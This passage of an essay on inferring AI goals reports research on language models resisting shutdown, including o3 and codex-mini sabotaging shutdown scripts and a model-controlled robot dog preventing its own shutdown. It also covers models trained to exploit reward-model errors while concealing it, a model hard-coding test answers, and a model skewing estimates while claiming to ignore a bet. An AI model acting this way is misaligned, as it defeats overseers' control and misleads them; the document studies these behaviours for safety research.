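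Suppose the tidying robot's memory contains a rule for counting the objects on the floor. Before each move, the robot predicts the count for several routes and takes the one with the lowest predicted count. If an engineer changed the robot to prefer higher counts, she would expect it to start scattering objects. If an observer had merely fitted an ordering to the robot's path, there would be no corresponding rule in the robot for her to edit.

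### The 2019 definition of a learned optimiser

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, define an optimiser by its internal structure. An optimiser searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score highly on an objective function that it explicitly represents. They were interested in neural networks that become optimisers through training. Training is itself an optimiser, because it searches for network settings that score well. If it produces a network that runs its own search, they call the network a *mesa-optimiser* and its objective function the *mesa-objective*. No programmer writes the mesa-objective, so it may differ from the objective used in training.

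Only a system that searches has a mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish it from the *behavioural objective*, which is what perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from the system's behaviour. Arguably even a brick has a behavioural objective, by the construction Shah used for the twitching robot, but Hubinger and colleagues consider such an objective neither interesting nor useful.

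Their example is an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might end up searching for doors or for red things, and either would earn full reward. An experimenter could find out which by painting the doors blue, much as Langosco and colleagues moved the coin. Someone who could read the agent's criterion directly would know without thinking of that test.

The definition excludes many systems that seem to pursue goals:

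- A bottle cap runs no search, although the person who designed it did.
- Most plants follow rules that evolution selected, without comparing options.
- A thermostat stores a target temperature and acts on what it senses, so it seems to pass Altair's test, but it doesn't search through possible actions.

Evolution is harder to classify. Ngo noticed that his first attempt at a definition excluded evolution, and thought he would probably have to broaden it. Hubinger and colleagues treat evolution as an optimiser that produced human brains, though they say the analogy won't survive intense scrutiny. Natural selection does test many variants, but nothing in it contains a representation of reproductive fitness. A strict reading of the definition therefore excludes evolution, even though evolution scores well on Yudkowsky's measure.

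These exclusions matter if the aim is to find dangerous systems. An enormous table listing the best reply to every chess position would win as many games as the search program that filled it in, without searching. Hubinger and colleagues say they are ultimately worried about systems that push coherently towards something unsafe. They assume that a system that searches will have coherent objectives, but admit in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for them. An auditor who finds no search in a system therefore can't conclude that it is safe.

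### Changing a plan inside a Sokoban player

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for planning in a neural network built without a planning procedure or an explicit model of its environment. The network plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. Planning helps because a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

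The network's memory has three layers, each laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square. Bush and colleagues guessed that a planner would represent two facts about each square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each fact had five possible values, the four directions and "never".

They looked for these answers with *linear probes*, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the numbers in the network's memory. A probe for one square had only 160 weights, so it had little capacity to solve the puzzle itself. Probes given the network's memory did far better than similar probes given only the board.

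When the researchers drew the decoded directions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. If the researchers made the player stand still for five moves, the arrows predicted its next moves more accurately.

But a network could contain information about its future moves without using it to choose them. Bush and colleagues therefore changed the network's plan. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the network normally took the short route. They then added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and its pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted the change as a success only if the network then solved the level by the long route.

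| Layer changed | Player's route: probe patterns | Player's route: random patterns | Box's route: probe patterns | Box's route: random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Each figure averages five sets of patterns tested on 200 levels, and the random patterns were about as strong as the real ones. Some sets of random patterns worked much better than others, so the difference is least convincing for boxes in the first layer. The difference is large elsewhere, and the decoded plans changed along with the behaviour. This is good evidence that the network uses the routes it represents.

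The experiment changed the network's plan but not its goal. A change counted as a success only if the boxes still reached the targets, and the researchers didn't look for a stored criterion that made the targets worth reaching. They also knew what the network had learned to do. A decoded route can be as ambiguous as the behaviour it predicts. In CoinRun's training levels, for example, a route to the coin would have looked the same as a route to the end of the level.

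### Putnam's rock

A probe translates numbers inside a network into words such as "left". If observers can choose any translation after the fact, they can retrofit a computation to the network, just as they could retrofit a preference ordering to behaviour.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam made an argument of this kind in *Representation and Reality* (1988). He claimed that every ordinary physical object implements every abstract machine that has a list of states and a rule for moving from each state to the next. Suppose a machine alternates between states A and B, and an observer watches a rock for four minutes. The rock is never in exactly the same state twice, because heat, light and other influences keep changing it slightly. Call its states in the four minutes r1, r2, r3 and r4. The observer can then define A as "r1 or r3" and B as "r2 or r4", so that the rock passes through A, B, A and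 B.

The same method works for any other sequence. If the machine is a planner with a stored goal, the rock has apparently carried out the machine's plan. This is the same method that let an observer fit an ordering to any path by ranking time-stamped states.

David Chalmers replied in a 1996 paper, *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, that Putnam's mapping covers only what the rock happened to do. The machine's rule also specifies what would happen if the machine were in a different state. The rock implements the machine only if it would have followed the rule from those other states too, and Putnam's definitions of A and B don't guarantee this. Adding this requirement is similar to running a system from a hundred starting states instead of one.

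Chalmers found that this condition was still too weak for machines that receive no input, because a rock with a clock and a dial attached could satisfy it. The dial records the machine's starting state and the clock counts the steps. No combination of readings recurs, so the observer can translate each one into the state the machine would have reached by then.

He therefore required the machine's state to have several parts, each corresponding to a separate part of the physical system, with those physical parts affecting one another according to the machine's rule. Under this condition, an observer who says that a robot stores a goal must identify the part that stores it, and changing that part must change the robot's actions in the predicted way.

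### Many explanations of one small network

Researchers who study the insides of neural networks use a test much like Chalmers's. They guess what algorithm the network is running and match the algorithm's variables to parts of the network. They run the network on one input while overwriting one of those parts with the value it would have had on another input. If the algorithm correctly predicts the output after every swap, the match is perfect.

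Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked whether tests of this kind identify a single explanation. They trained a tiny network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Of the several algorithms that compute XOR, one checks that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another checks whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first.

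The network was small enough to search exhaustively for *circuits*, parts of the network that can do the task on their own. The researchers found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each could be read as a set of logic gates in 535.8 ways, giving about 45,500 explanations in total. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched them under swaps. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in 159 ways altogether.

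Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number but still left more than one. These are toy networks, and Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not occur in large language models, but they argue that someone would then have to show why it disappears.

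One response is that an explanation need not be unique if it helps people predict and control the network. That seems reasonable for XOR, which has only four possible pairs of inputs, so every perfect explanation predicts the same outputs. It is less reassuring for attributing goals, because two accounts of a language model could both fit every test so far but predict different behaviour when the model has more power or less supervision. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that simplicity can identify the right explanation, since it seems arbitrary to reject an entirely different one for using one more neuron.

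### Mapping any network to any algorithm

A concept may also be spread over many neurons, so researchers often transform a layer's activity mathematically before looking for an algorithm's variables in it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the transformation can be as complicated as the researcher likes, the swapping test excludes nothing. Any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs the task, under five conditions:

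1. The possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite.
2. No layer loses information about the input.
3. Every layer has some pattern of activity that would produce each output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
5. The network gives the right answers.

Roughly, the second condition means that a layer's activity always identifies the input. A complex enough transformation can therefore compute the algorithm's variables from that activity, even if the network never computes them. The third condition means that, for any swap, some pattern of activity produces the output the algorithm predicts.

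The proof doesn't show that anyone could find such a transformation in practice, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn one. They used Pythia language models and sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". Their candidate algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a flexible transformation, the algorithm perfectly matched even untrained models on examples that the researchers had kept back for testing. Those models had random settings and couldn't do the task at all, so the algorithm must have come from the transformation.

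The method didn't always succeed. In a simpler task that involved comparing inputs, one candidate algorithm stayed at about 50% accuracy even with the flexible transformation. Further experiments suggested that the transformation was too small.

Restricting researchers to *linear* transformations, which can only take weighted sums, prevents most of this. When the researchers tracked the largest model as it trained on the sentence task, a linear transformation gave a near-perfect match only once the model was fully trained. But there is evidence that networks represent some concepts in non-linear ways, which a linear method would miss. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma because they know of no principled way to trade the accuracy of a match against the complexity of the transformation. Researchers who work with probes have tried penalising complexity, for example by description length,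 but have not agreed on a solution.

The Sokoban study holds up fairly well against this objection. Its probes were small and linear, the researchers compared them with probes that saw only the board, and random patterns changed the player's route much less reliably than the patterns the probes had found. But if a linear probe failed to find a goal in some other network, the goal could still be there in a form the probe can't detect.

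### Auditing a model with a known objective

Methods for finding a system's goals are easiest to judge when somebody already knows what those goals are. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it.

The objective concerned *reward models*, programs that score a language model's answers during training by imitating human judgements. The researchers wrote fictional documents in which reward models make 52 specific mistakes, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. After training a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on these documents, they rewarded it for exploiting 47 of the mistakes. They also trained it to conceal what it was doing.

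A model that exploits 47 mistakes might simply have learned 47 habits. To rule this out, Marks and colleagues checked the five mistakes that they had never rewarded the model for exploiting, and it exploited those more often too. They also gave it news articles that described a new mistake, then asked about something unrelated. It tended to exploit the new mistake, more so than when the articles attributed the same preference to other groups, such as mathematicians. Separate habits would not explain either result, so this is strong evidence for the broader objective. However, the evidence is behavioural. They define a model as having an objective if it acts consistently with pursuing it in many settings, including new ones, whether or not it represents the objective internally.

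The four teams didn't know how the researchers had trained the model or what its objective was.

| Team | Model access | Training data | Time until discovery | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights | Yes | 1.5 hours | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights | Yes | 11 hours | 31 |
| 3 | Weights, but used only conversation and sampling | Yes | 6 hours | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation and sampling only | No | Failed after more than 14 hours | More than 70 |

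The first two teams used *sparse autoencoders*, which break a network's activity into many features that people can often interpret. A researcher on Team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with concerning behaviour and looked at which features became active. One feature led the researcher to the fictional documents, which made up one in 10,000 texts in the sample of general training data. Team 3 wasn't allowed to use sparse autoencoders. It started the model's replies with phrases suggesting secret notes and noticed that the continuations mentioned reward models. It planned to search the data for that term, but a coincidence involving a fictional person's name led it to the documents first.

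These results support the value of access to training data more clearly than the value of access to a model's internals. Team 3 never used the weights, and a later analysis showed that an ordinary search by meaning could have replaced Team 1's method. The comparison is confounded because the teams also differed in size and experience. The documents also stated the key facts outright, which made the task easier for anyone who had access to the documents.

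Team 4 noticed many of the model's odd habits but couldn't rule out that the developers had trained it directly to have each one. With the training data, the team could have ruled out many of those explanations, because the data contained no examples of some of the habits. The team could in principle have succeeded without the data, since the model would describe all 52 mistakes if asked about the right fictional study, but the team had no reason to ask about it.

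### Larger tests in 2026

One model can't show which auditing methods work in general. In 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues trained their own version of the model and released it for other researchers to study (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). In February 2026, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues released 56 more models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours (*AuditBench*). One behaviour is a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another is giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

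An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, rather than human teams, investigated each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. When the agent could only use ordinary conversation, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0% by using a second AI model to write many different openings, which the target model continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. Tools for inspecting the network's internals helped with some models, but none did as well overall as the best tools that only sampled text.

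Success depended heavily on how the researchers trained the models. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% when they taught the behaviour through documents and used a weaker method to stop the model confessing. The rate was 22.2% when they taught it through example conversations and used a stronger method, and most tools then did worse than conversation alone.

The investigating agent often missed a model's behaviour even when a tool found relevant evidence inside the model. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers only for the test cases. A sparse autoencoder found features related to competitive programming in this model, but the agent kept asking general coding questions and missed the cheating. Another tool altered a model's activity to make it more honest, but this often led the model to admit to faults it didn't have,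 and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%. An auditor who trusted such confessions could attribute to a model a goal it has never acted on.

Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that the way a tool is set up for the agent matters as much as the technique behind it, though more capable agents may depend less on the setup. Their benchmark mostly tests whether an auditor can identify a behaviour, and an auditor can correctly report that a model flatters people without knowing whether the flattery serves some further purpose. The researchers also implanted every behaviour through narrow extra training, which can leave unusually clear traces inside a network. Goals that arise gradually during ordinary training may be harder to find.

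## Fitting preferences to language models' choices

A simpler way to look for a language model's goals is to describe many pairs of outcomes, ask the model to pick one from each pair, and look for a preference ordering that fits its choices. The researcher still fits the ordering after seeing the behaviour, but this time there may be no ordering that fits.

### Choices that no ordering fits

Some ordering always fits a path that never revisits a state, because each state can be ranked above the one before it. Someone who chooses the questions can also ask a model to compare the first and last options in such a sequence, and the answer may rule out every ordering. If a model picks a kayak over a horse, a horse over a parrot and a parrot over a kayak, no ordering fits those choices as strict preferences.

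With n options there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If the model must choose one option from each pair, there are 2^(n(n − 1)/2) possible patterns of choices, but only n! of them fit an ordering of the options.

| Options | Pairs | Patterns of choice | Patterns that fit an ordering | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | 12% |
| 10 | 45 | 35 trillion | 3.6 million | 1 in 10 million |

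If someone writes down an ordering of ten options beforehand and it predicts all 45 pairwise choices, it gives 45 bits of evidence against random choice. Choosing the ordering afterwards from the 3.6 million possible ones reduces this by about 22 bits, to 23.

As with the fruit trader, the observer must not split outcomes too finely. If "a kayak instead of a horse" and "a kayak instead of a parrot" count as different outcomes, some preference ordering fits any pattern of choices.

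Economists call preferences inferred from choices *revealed preferences*, and often infer them from what people buy. Suppose a shopper buys one apple and four bananas in a week when four apples and one banana would have cost less. The next week prices change, and the shopper buys four apples and one banana when the first basket would have cost less. No utility function that always rises with more fruit fits both purchases, because it would have to rank each basket above the other. In 1967 Sidney Afriat proved that, roughly speaking, if a finite list of purchases contains no loops of this kind, some such function fits it. The requirement that the function rise with more fruit is essential, because a function that values all baskets equally would fit any purchases.

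If a model's choices contain no loops, such as choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A, that doesn't show that the model cares about the outcomes. A program that always picks the description that comes first alphabetically would also make choices without loops, and a ranking of the options would predict those choices perfectly.

### The utilities fitted to 23 models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, put questions of this kind to 23 language models, from small open models to GPT-4o. They wrote 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. Each question described two outcomes and asked which the model would prefer, and the model had to answer only "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times and averaged the answers over both orders of the options. Since 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs, a program chose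 which pairs to ask about, favouring pairs in which neither outcome seemed strongly preferred and outcomes it had rarely compared.

They then fitted a *random-utility model*, in which the value of each outcome varies around an average. If outcome x has average utility μₓ and variance σₓ², the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, if the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the language model should choose x 84% of the time. The formula allows for hesitation but not for loops in the more frequent choices, because the outcome with the higher average must always win more than half the time. A good fit is therefore informative.

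The fit improved with capability, which Mazeika and colleagues measured by scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They also sampled sets of three outcomes and estimated how often the preferences formed a loop. The largest models' preferences did so less than 1% of the time, compared with 25% if each choice were a coin flip. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility. Linear probes could predict the fitted utilities from the larger models' internal activity. As with the Sokoban player's plans, though, decoding something doesn't by itself show that the network uses it.

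Some of the inferred values were disturbing. GPT-4o appeared to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and one life in Japan as much as about ten in the United States. Larger models were also more opposed to having their values changed, though Mazeika and colleagues don't claim that current models actively resist such changes. More reassuringly, larger models were more averse to coercive power.

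Mazeika and colleagues calculated the figure of ten lives to one by asking about different numbers of lives and fitting a curve for each country, U(N) = a ln N + b. If two countries have the same value of a, a rate of ten to one means that changing the nationality shifts the utility as much as multiplying the number of lives by ten. The exchange rate can therefore be extreme even if nationality has only a small effect on a model's choices, provided the number of lives also has little effect.

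Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". That conclusion combines three claims: that a model's answers fit an ordering, that the ordering stays the same when the questions change in ways that shouldn't matter, and that it guides the model's actions. The evidence for these claims varies a good deal.

### Whether the answers fit an ordering

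Other researchers have reproduced the basic fit with newer models. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested GPT-5.4 mini and six models from Chinese developers on outcomes involving religions, animals, countries and policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held back for testing, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and topic.

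*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4, and made each model carry out the task it chose. When models chose which of two questions to answer, more capable ones produced fewer loops (a correlation of −0.67). Some of the loops came from models that strongly favoured the option in a particular position. Without those models, the correlation was −0.60. For professional tasks, such as an estate agent's, the correlation after the same exclusion was only −0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance with 13 models.

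Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that a fixed list of outcomes makes the test too easy. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and turned each into a ladder of seven statements, with three less desirable versions below the original and three more desirable ones above it. They kept 100 ladders after checking that another AI model agreed with the order of the rungs. They then asked models to choose between each rung and each of 30 fixed statements, repeating the question 20 times per pair. If a model's preferences are coherent, it should choose a higher rung over a given statement at least as often as it chooses a lower rung over that statement.

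On average, models met this condition all the way up the ladder in 59.5% of cases. The figure ranged from 10.1% for a version of GLM-4.5 trained only to predict text to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. Misunderstanding the ladders can't explain most of the failures, because models picked the higher of two rungs about 97% of the time when they compared them directly. A model could prefer rung five to rung four and still choose rung four more often than rung five when each was paired with the same third outcome.

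Coherence didn't rise steadily with size either. Without reasoning, the smallest version of GPT-5.4 passed in 25.3% of cases, the middle one in 54.1% and the largest in 41.3%. Reasoning before answering raised the figures to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%.

These results weaken the claim of a single coherent ordering, but the pass rate is a crude measure that depends on decisiveness as well as coherence. One small dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure, while a model that always picks the ladder's statement passes even if the rungs don't affect its choices. Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate and unusually flat curves. Apart from small reversals, the GLM-4.5 model with the lowest pass rate followed a steady trend about as closely as any other model.

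There is good evidence that a preference ordering over a fixed list of outcomes fits the answers of many models from 2024 to 2026. It is much less clear that the ordering extends to slightly different outcomes, or that scale alone makes it more coherent.

### Whether the ordering survives a change of question

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini depended on superficial features of the questions. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, rephrased the request, relabelled the options and placed questions after long software-engineering logs. The utilities remained highly correlated across these changes. This counts against explanations like the alphabetical rule, which would give a different ordering in each language.

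High correlations between answers to different wordings of a question are less informative about close comparisons. When a list includes both a fall in global poverty and an asteroid impact, almost any wording will produce some agreement about which outcomes are good. Two wordings could produce similar answers in such cases and still produce different answers about which of two countries' citizens to save.

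The order of the options raises a similar problem. On close comparisons, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. Averaging over both orders turns these answers into a 50–50 split, and the utilities then fit much better. But averaging should also improve the fit if a habit of choosing one letter overrides a weak preference, so the improvement doesn't settle whether the habit expresses indifference. Wang and colleagues count loops caused by such habits as incoherence, whatever the reason for the habits.

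In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) made larger changes to the format. They tested five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the list of answers, or asking for an answer's number instead of its text, often shifted the responses by more than the standard deviation between different countries' average answers (0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1).

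In another experiment, the models judged pairs of job application letters that differed in cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, with 100 pairs for each of six cultural dimensions. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the results on three dimensions. So did telling the model that it was a hiring manager, an applicant or a career coach. Changing the number of points on the rating scale affected five dimensions, but the largest shift was about a quarter the size of the largest shift from changing the role.

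Khan and colleagues also retested GPT-4o's apparent ranking of nationalities, using the 11 countries from the earlier study. GPT-4o favoured some countries over others when asked for a rating on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but it chose the neutral answer for every pair of countries when given a five-point scale.

This shows that the ranking depends on the format, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o values all lives equally. Training may have taught it to give the neutral answer whenever one is available, and Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that it might deny such preferences if asked outright. Khan and colleagues also averaged ratings rather than calculating exchange rates. A more revealing question would offer the neutral answer with unequal numbers, such as ten American lives against one Japanese life. A model that valued lives equally would save the ten. Still, an ordering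 that appears only under forced choice is a poor guide to what the model does when it can decline to choose, as it can in most real situations.

Later work is also mixed. Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, studied how nine open-weight models distribute preferences over flights, restaurants and consumer products. The results held up when the prompt or the order of the options changed, but the models disagreed substantially with one another. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that most models preferred equal splits when dividing money, but that hiding the social context changed their choices. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tests whether one stable utility function can reproduce models' numerical judgements, and notes that even a pass would apply only to the items and prompts tested.

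The evidence that preferences are stable is therefore strongest for small changes of wording in GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and the nine open-weight models. It is weak for changes that give a model another way to answer or another role.

### Whether the ordering guides what a model does

Most of Mazeika and colleagues' questions are about hypothetical outcomes, so they measure *stated preferences*. In a further test, they asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire, and found that the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. These choices were also hypothetical, so the answers are still stated preferences.

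*Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) compares the principles that models endorse with their choices in concrete scenarios, which it calls revealed preferences. Wang and colleagues object that a model told it is controlling a runaway trolley isn't facing a choice about a trolley. In their own experiments, choosing a task meant having to do it. Models chose the shorter version more often for tedious tasks, such as sorting words, than for creative ones. They also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. This is good evidence that the 20 models have consistent tendencies when choosing work, but it doesn't show that the utilities inferred from hypothetical questions produce those tendencies.

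Zhou and Ackerman tested that link by asking seven models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. They told each model that if its work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome, which was one the same model had ranked either high or low. Other AI models then judged pairs of texts without knowing which outcome was at stake. Zhou and Ackerman also changed the prompt in other ways to check that the models could vary the quality of their work and that the judges would notice.

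| Version tested | Version compared with it | How often the tested version won |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranked high | Outcome it ranked low | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort | No appeal | 76.8% |
| Model told it is "world-class" | Model told it is "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is consistent with chance, and its 95% confidence interval is narrow (48.7% to 53.6%), so any average effect was probably small. The models wrote worse texts when success would fund something harmful, so they responded to at least some consequences, but their ranking of other outcomes didn't affect how well they worked. This doesn't show that the rankings never matter, because a conscientious translator might also do equally good work for a charity she loves and one she dislikes.

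Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied five frontier models in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* According to Zhou and Ackerman's summary, the models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusal patterns, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

Preferences can also influence answers that should not depend on them. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that the estimate would decide whether a donation went to a good or a bad cause. In one example, the good cause would get the money if the estimate was 40 million or less. Claude Opus 4.6 first calculated 54 million, then revised its assumptions until it reached 36 million, while claiming to ignore the bet. Most models' estimates showed some bias of this kind.

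In that experiment, the researchers inferred the values from the same behaviour that the values were meant to explain, and they acknowledge the risk of attributing the wrong ones. Another of their experiments avoids this problem. They first asked models how much they liked various leisure activities. In a separate conversation, a user who couldn't decide between two activities asked the model to pick one at random. For GPT models, Gemini models and some Claude models, the picks correlated with the stated preferences. The stated preferences therefore predicted behaviour in a different task, even though the user had asked for a random choice.

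Preferences inferred from questionnaires also may not carry over to other settings. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares preferences estimated from standard questionnaires with those estimated from strategic games. Models placed more weight on their partner's payoff and on the environment in the questionnaires than in the games, so predictions based on the questionnaires would have overestimated how generously the models played.

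In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ask a model how likely various possibilities are and what it would decide, then find the preferences that best explain its decisions. Asking about the probabilities separately makes it harder to mistake an odd belief for an odd preference. As in inverse reinforcement learning, however, the researchers have to assume how the model turns beliefs and preferences into decisions.

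The evidence that fitted preferences guide action is strongest for advice, refusals and choices between options, and weakest for effort. Betley and colleagues found that models worked harder to complete a money transfer when they favoured the recipient, which seems to conflict with Zhou and Ackerman's result. However, Betley and colleagues describe their experiment as exploratory, and the two studies used different models and tasks. Repeating both tasks with the same models would show whether preferences affect effort only when the work itself brings about the preferred outcome, and not when a sponsor promises that outcome as a prize.

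## Inferring motives from incidents with AI agents

When an AI agent does something alarming, people trying to work out its goal have a record of what it did, perhaps some written reasoning, and several goals that fit. They usually can't test those goals by changing the environment, as researchers did by moving the coin in CoinRun. They also don't know the right answer beforehand, unlike researchers who plant hidden objectives for auditors to find. How much they can settle depends largely on whether anyone can run the episode again under different conditions. Researchers could do this with the shutdown experiments of 2025, but investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face had to work mostly from transcripts.

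### Models that interfered with a shutdown

In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) gave AI models a series of simple maths problems. Partway through, a message warned each model that the computer it was running on would shut down. Some models changed or disabled the shutdown script and carried on with the problems. OpenAI's o3 did this in 79 of 100 runs.

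At least four explanations fit that behaviour:

- The model values its own survival.
- It is determined to finish the problems, and a shutdown would prevent that.
- It is trying to follow its instructions but can't tell which of them matters most.
- It is acting out a familiar story about a machine that refuses to die.

The team at Palisade Research then told the models to allow themselves to be shut down. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in every run, but three OpenAI models still sabotaged the shutdown script in some runs. Critics replied that the instructions conflicted, since a model that allowed the shutdown couldn't finish its task. When the researchers added that the model should allow the shutdown even if its task was incomplete, OpenAI's codex-mini still prevented it in 47% of runs.

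A further change to the prompt, warning the model that it would never run again, substantially increased resistance in every model tested. This seemed to favour survival as the motive, but Schlatter and colleagues thought the models probably recognised the situation as fictional. A model acting out a story would also respond to such a dramatic warning, so the increase doesn't distinguish role-play from a real preference for survival.

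### Changing the instructions

Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind examined the question in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* (2025). In their version of the test, a model ran a command to fetch each problem and had to submit all its answers at the end. The third problem came with a notice that running the command again would shut the machine down. They counted a run as compliant only if the model ran the command immediately. The table gives their results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs for each version.

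| Version of the test | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Instructions don't mention a shutdown | 7% |
| Instructions warn of a possible shutdown and tell the model to comply | 84% |
| Instructions also give the shutdown priority over everything else and explain how to comply | 100% |
| Instructions add that a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

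The model complied in 7% of runs, but it didn't sabotage the shutdown in all the others. It often tried to submit its answers early, save its work or read the script, which also counted as failing to comply. The perfect scores don't rule out resistance, but with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate is probably below 0.3%.

If the model had a strong desire to survive, it should have resisted after it had finished the problems, and especially when it faced replacement. It did not resist in either case. This pattern fits a model that was trying to finish its task or was unsure which instruction took priority. Gemini's written reasoning supports this. Whenever the model failed to comply after the advance warning, it wrote that it needed to complete its task or avoid losing its progress.

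Retrofitting is a risk here too, because the researchers revised their wording after seeing how the model failed, and someone who tries enough prompts may find one that eliminates a behaviour by luck. They guarded against this by trying the same wording on o3 and o4-mini, neither of which resisted in 500 runs. A commenter on the Palisade post independently rewrote the test as a game in which a model earned points for solving problems until a shutdown notice appeared, and afterwards only for allowing the shutdown. This reduced sabotage to at most one run in 100 for each model. Adding a warning that the model would never run again raised the figure to at most two in 100. The commenter suspected that these models act as though an automatic grader is about to mark them, as one would have in training.

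### Finishing a task and staying alive

Some researchers find the models' resistance worrying even if they resisted only to finish their task. Avoiding shutdown is a *convergent instrumental goal*, meaning it helps achieve many different final goals. In the discussion of Google DeepMind's results, one commenter argued that the models had recognised this but gave explicit instructions more weight. No set of instructions can cover every harmful step that might help with a task, and the commenter expected training on longer tasks to strengthen this kind of instrumental reasoning.

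One of the researchers replied that a model may resist shutdown because it would interrupt the model's current task, or because training has given the model a general tendency to preserve itself. He thought the first explanation was enough to account for the results. The commenter answered that the first was what worried him, since a more capable model would realise that the same reasoning applied to many other tasks.

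The experiments are evidence against a strong general tendency, because the models complied once they had nothing left to finish. But the experiments can't show what a more capable model would do with a task that never ends.

Palisade later tested 13 models, with similar results. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarises the results for the three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4. They resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when they had no instruction to allow it, and in 2%, 0% and 72% of runs respectively when they did. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when Palisade told it to comply even if this interrupted its task, but in only 2% when Palisade gave the instruction priority over all others.

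Another test put a language model in control of a robot dog that patrolled a room. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* reports that when the model saw someone press the dog's shutdown button, it sometimes acted to prevent the shutdown. Explicitly instructing the model to allow shutdown reduced the resistance in simulated trials but didn't eliminate it.

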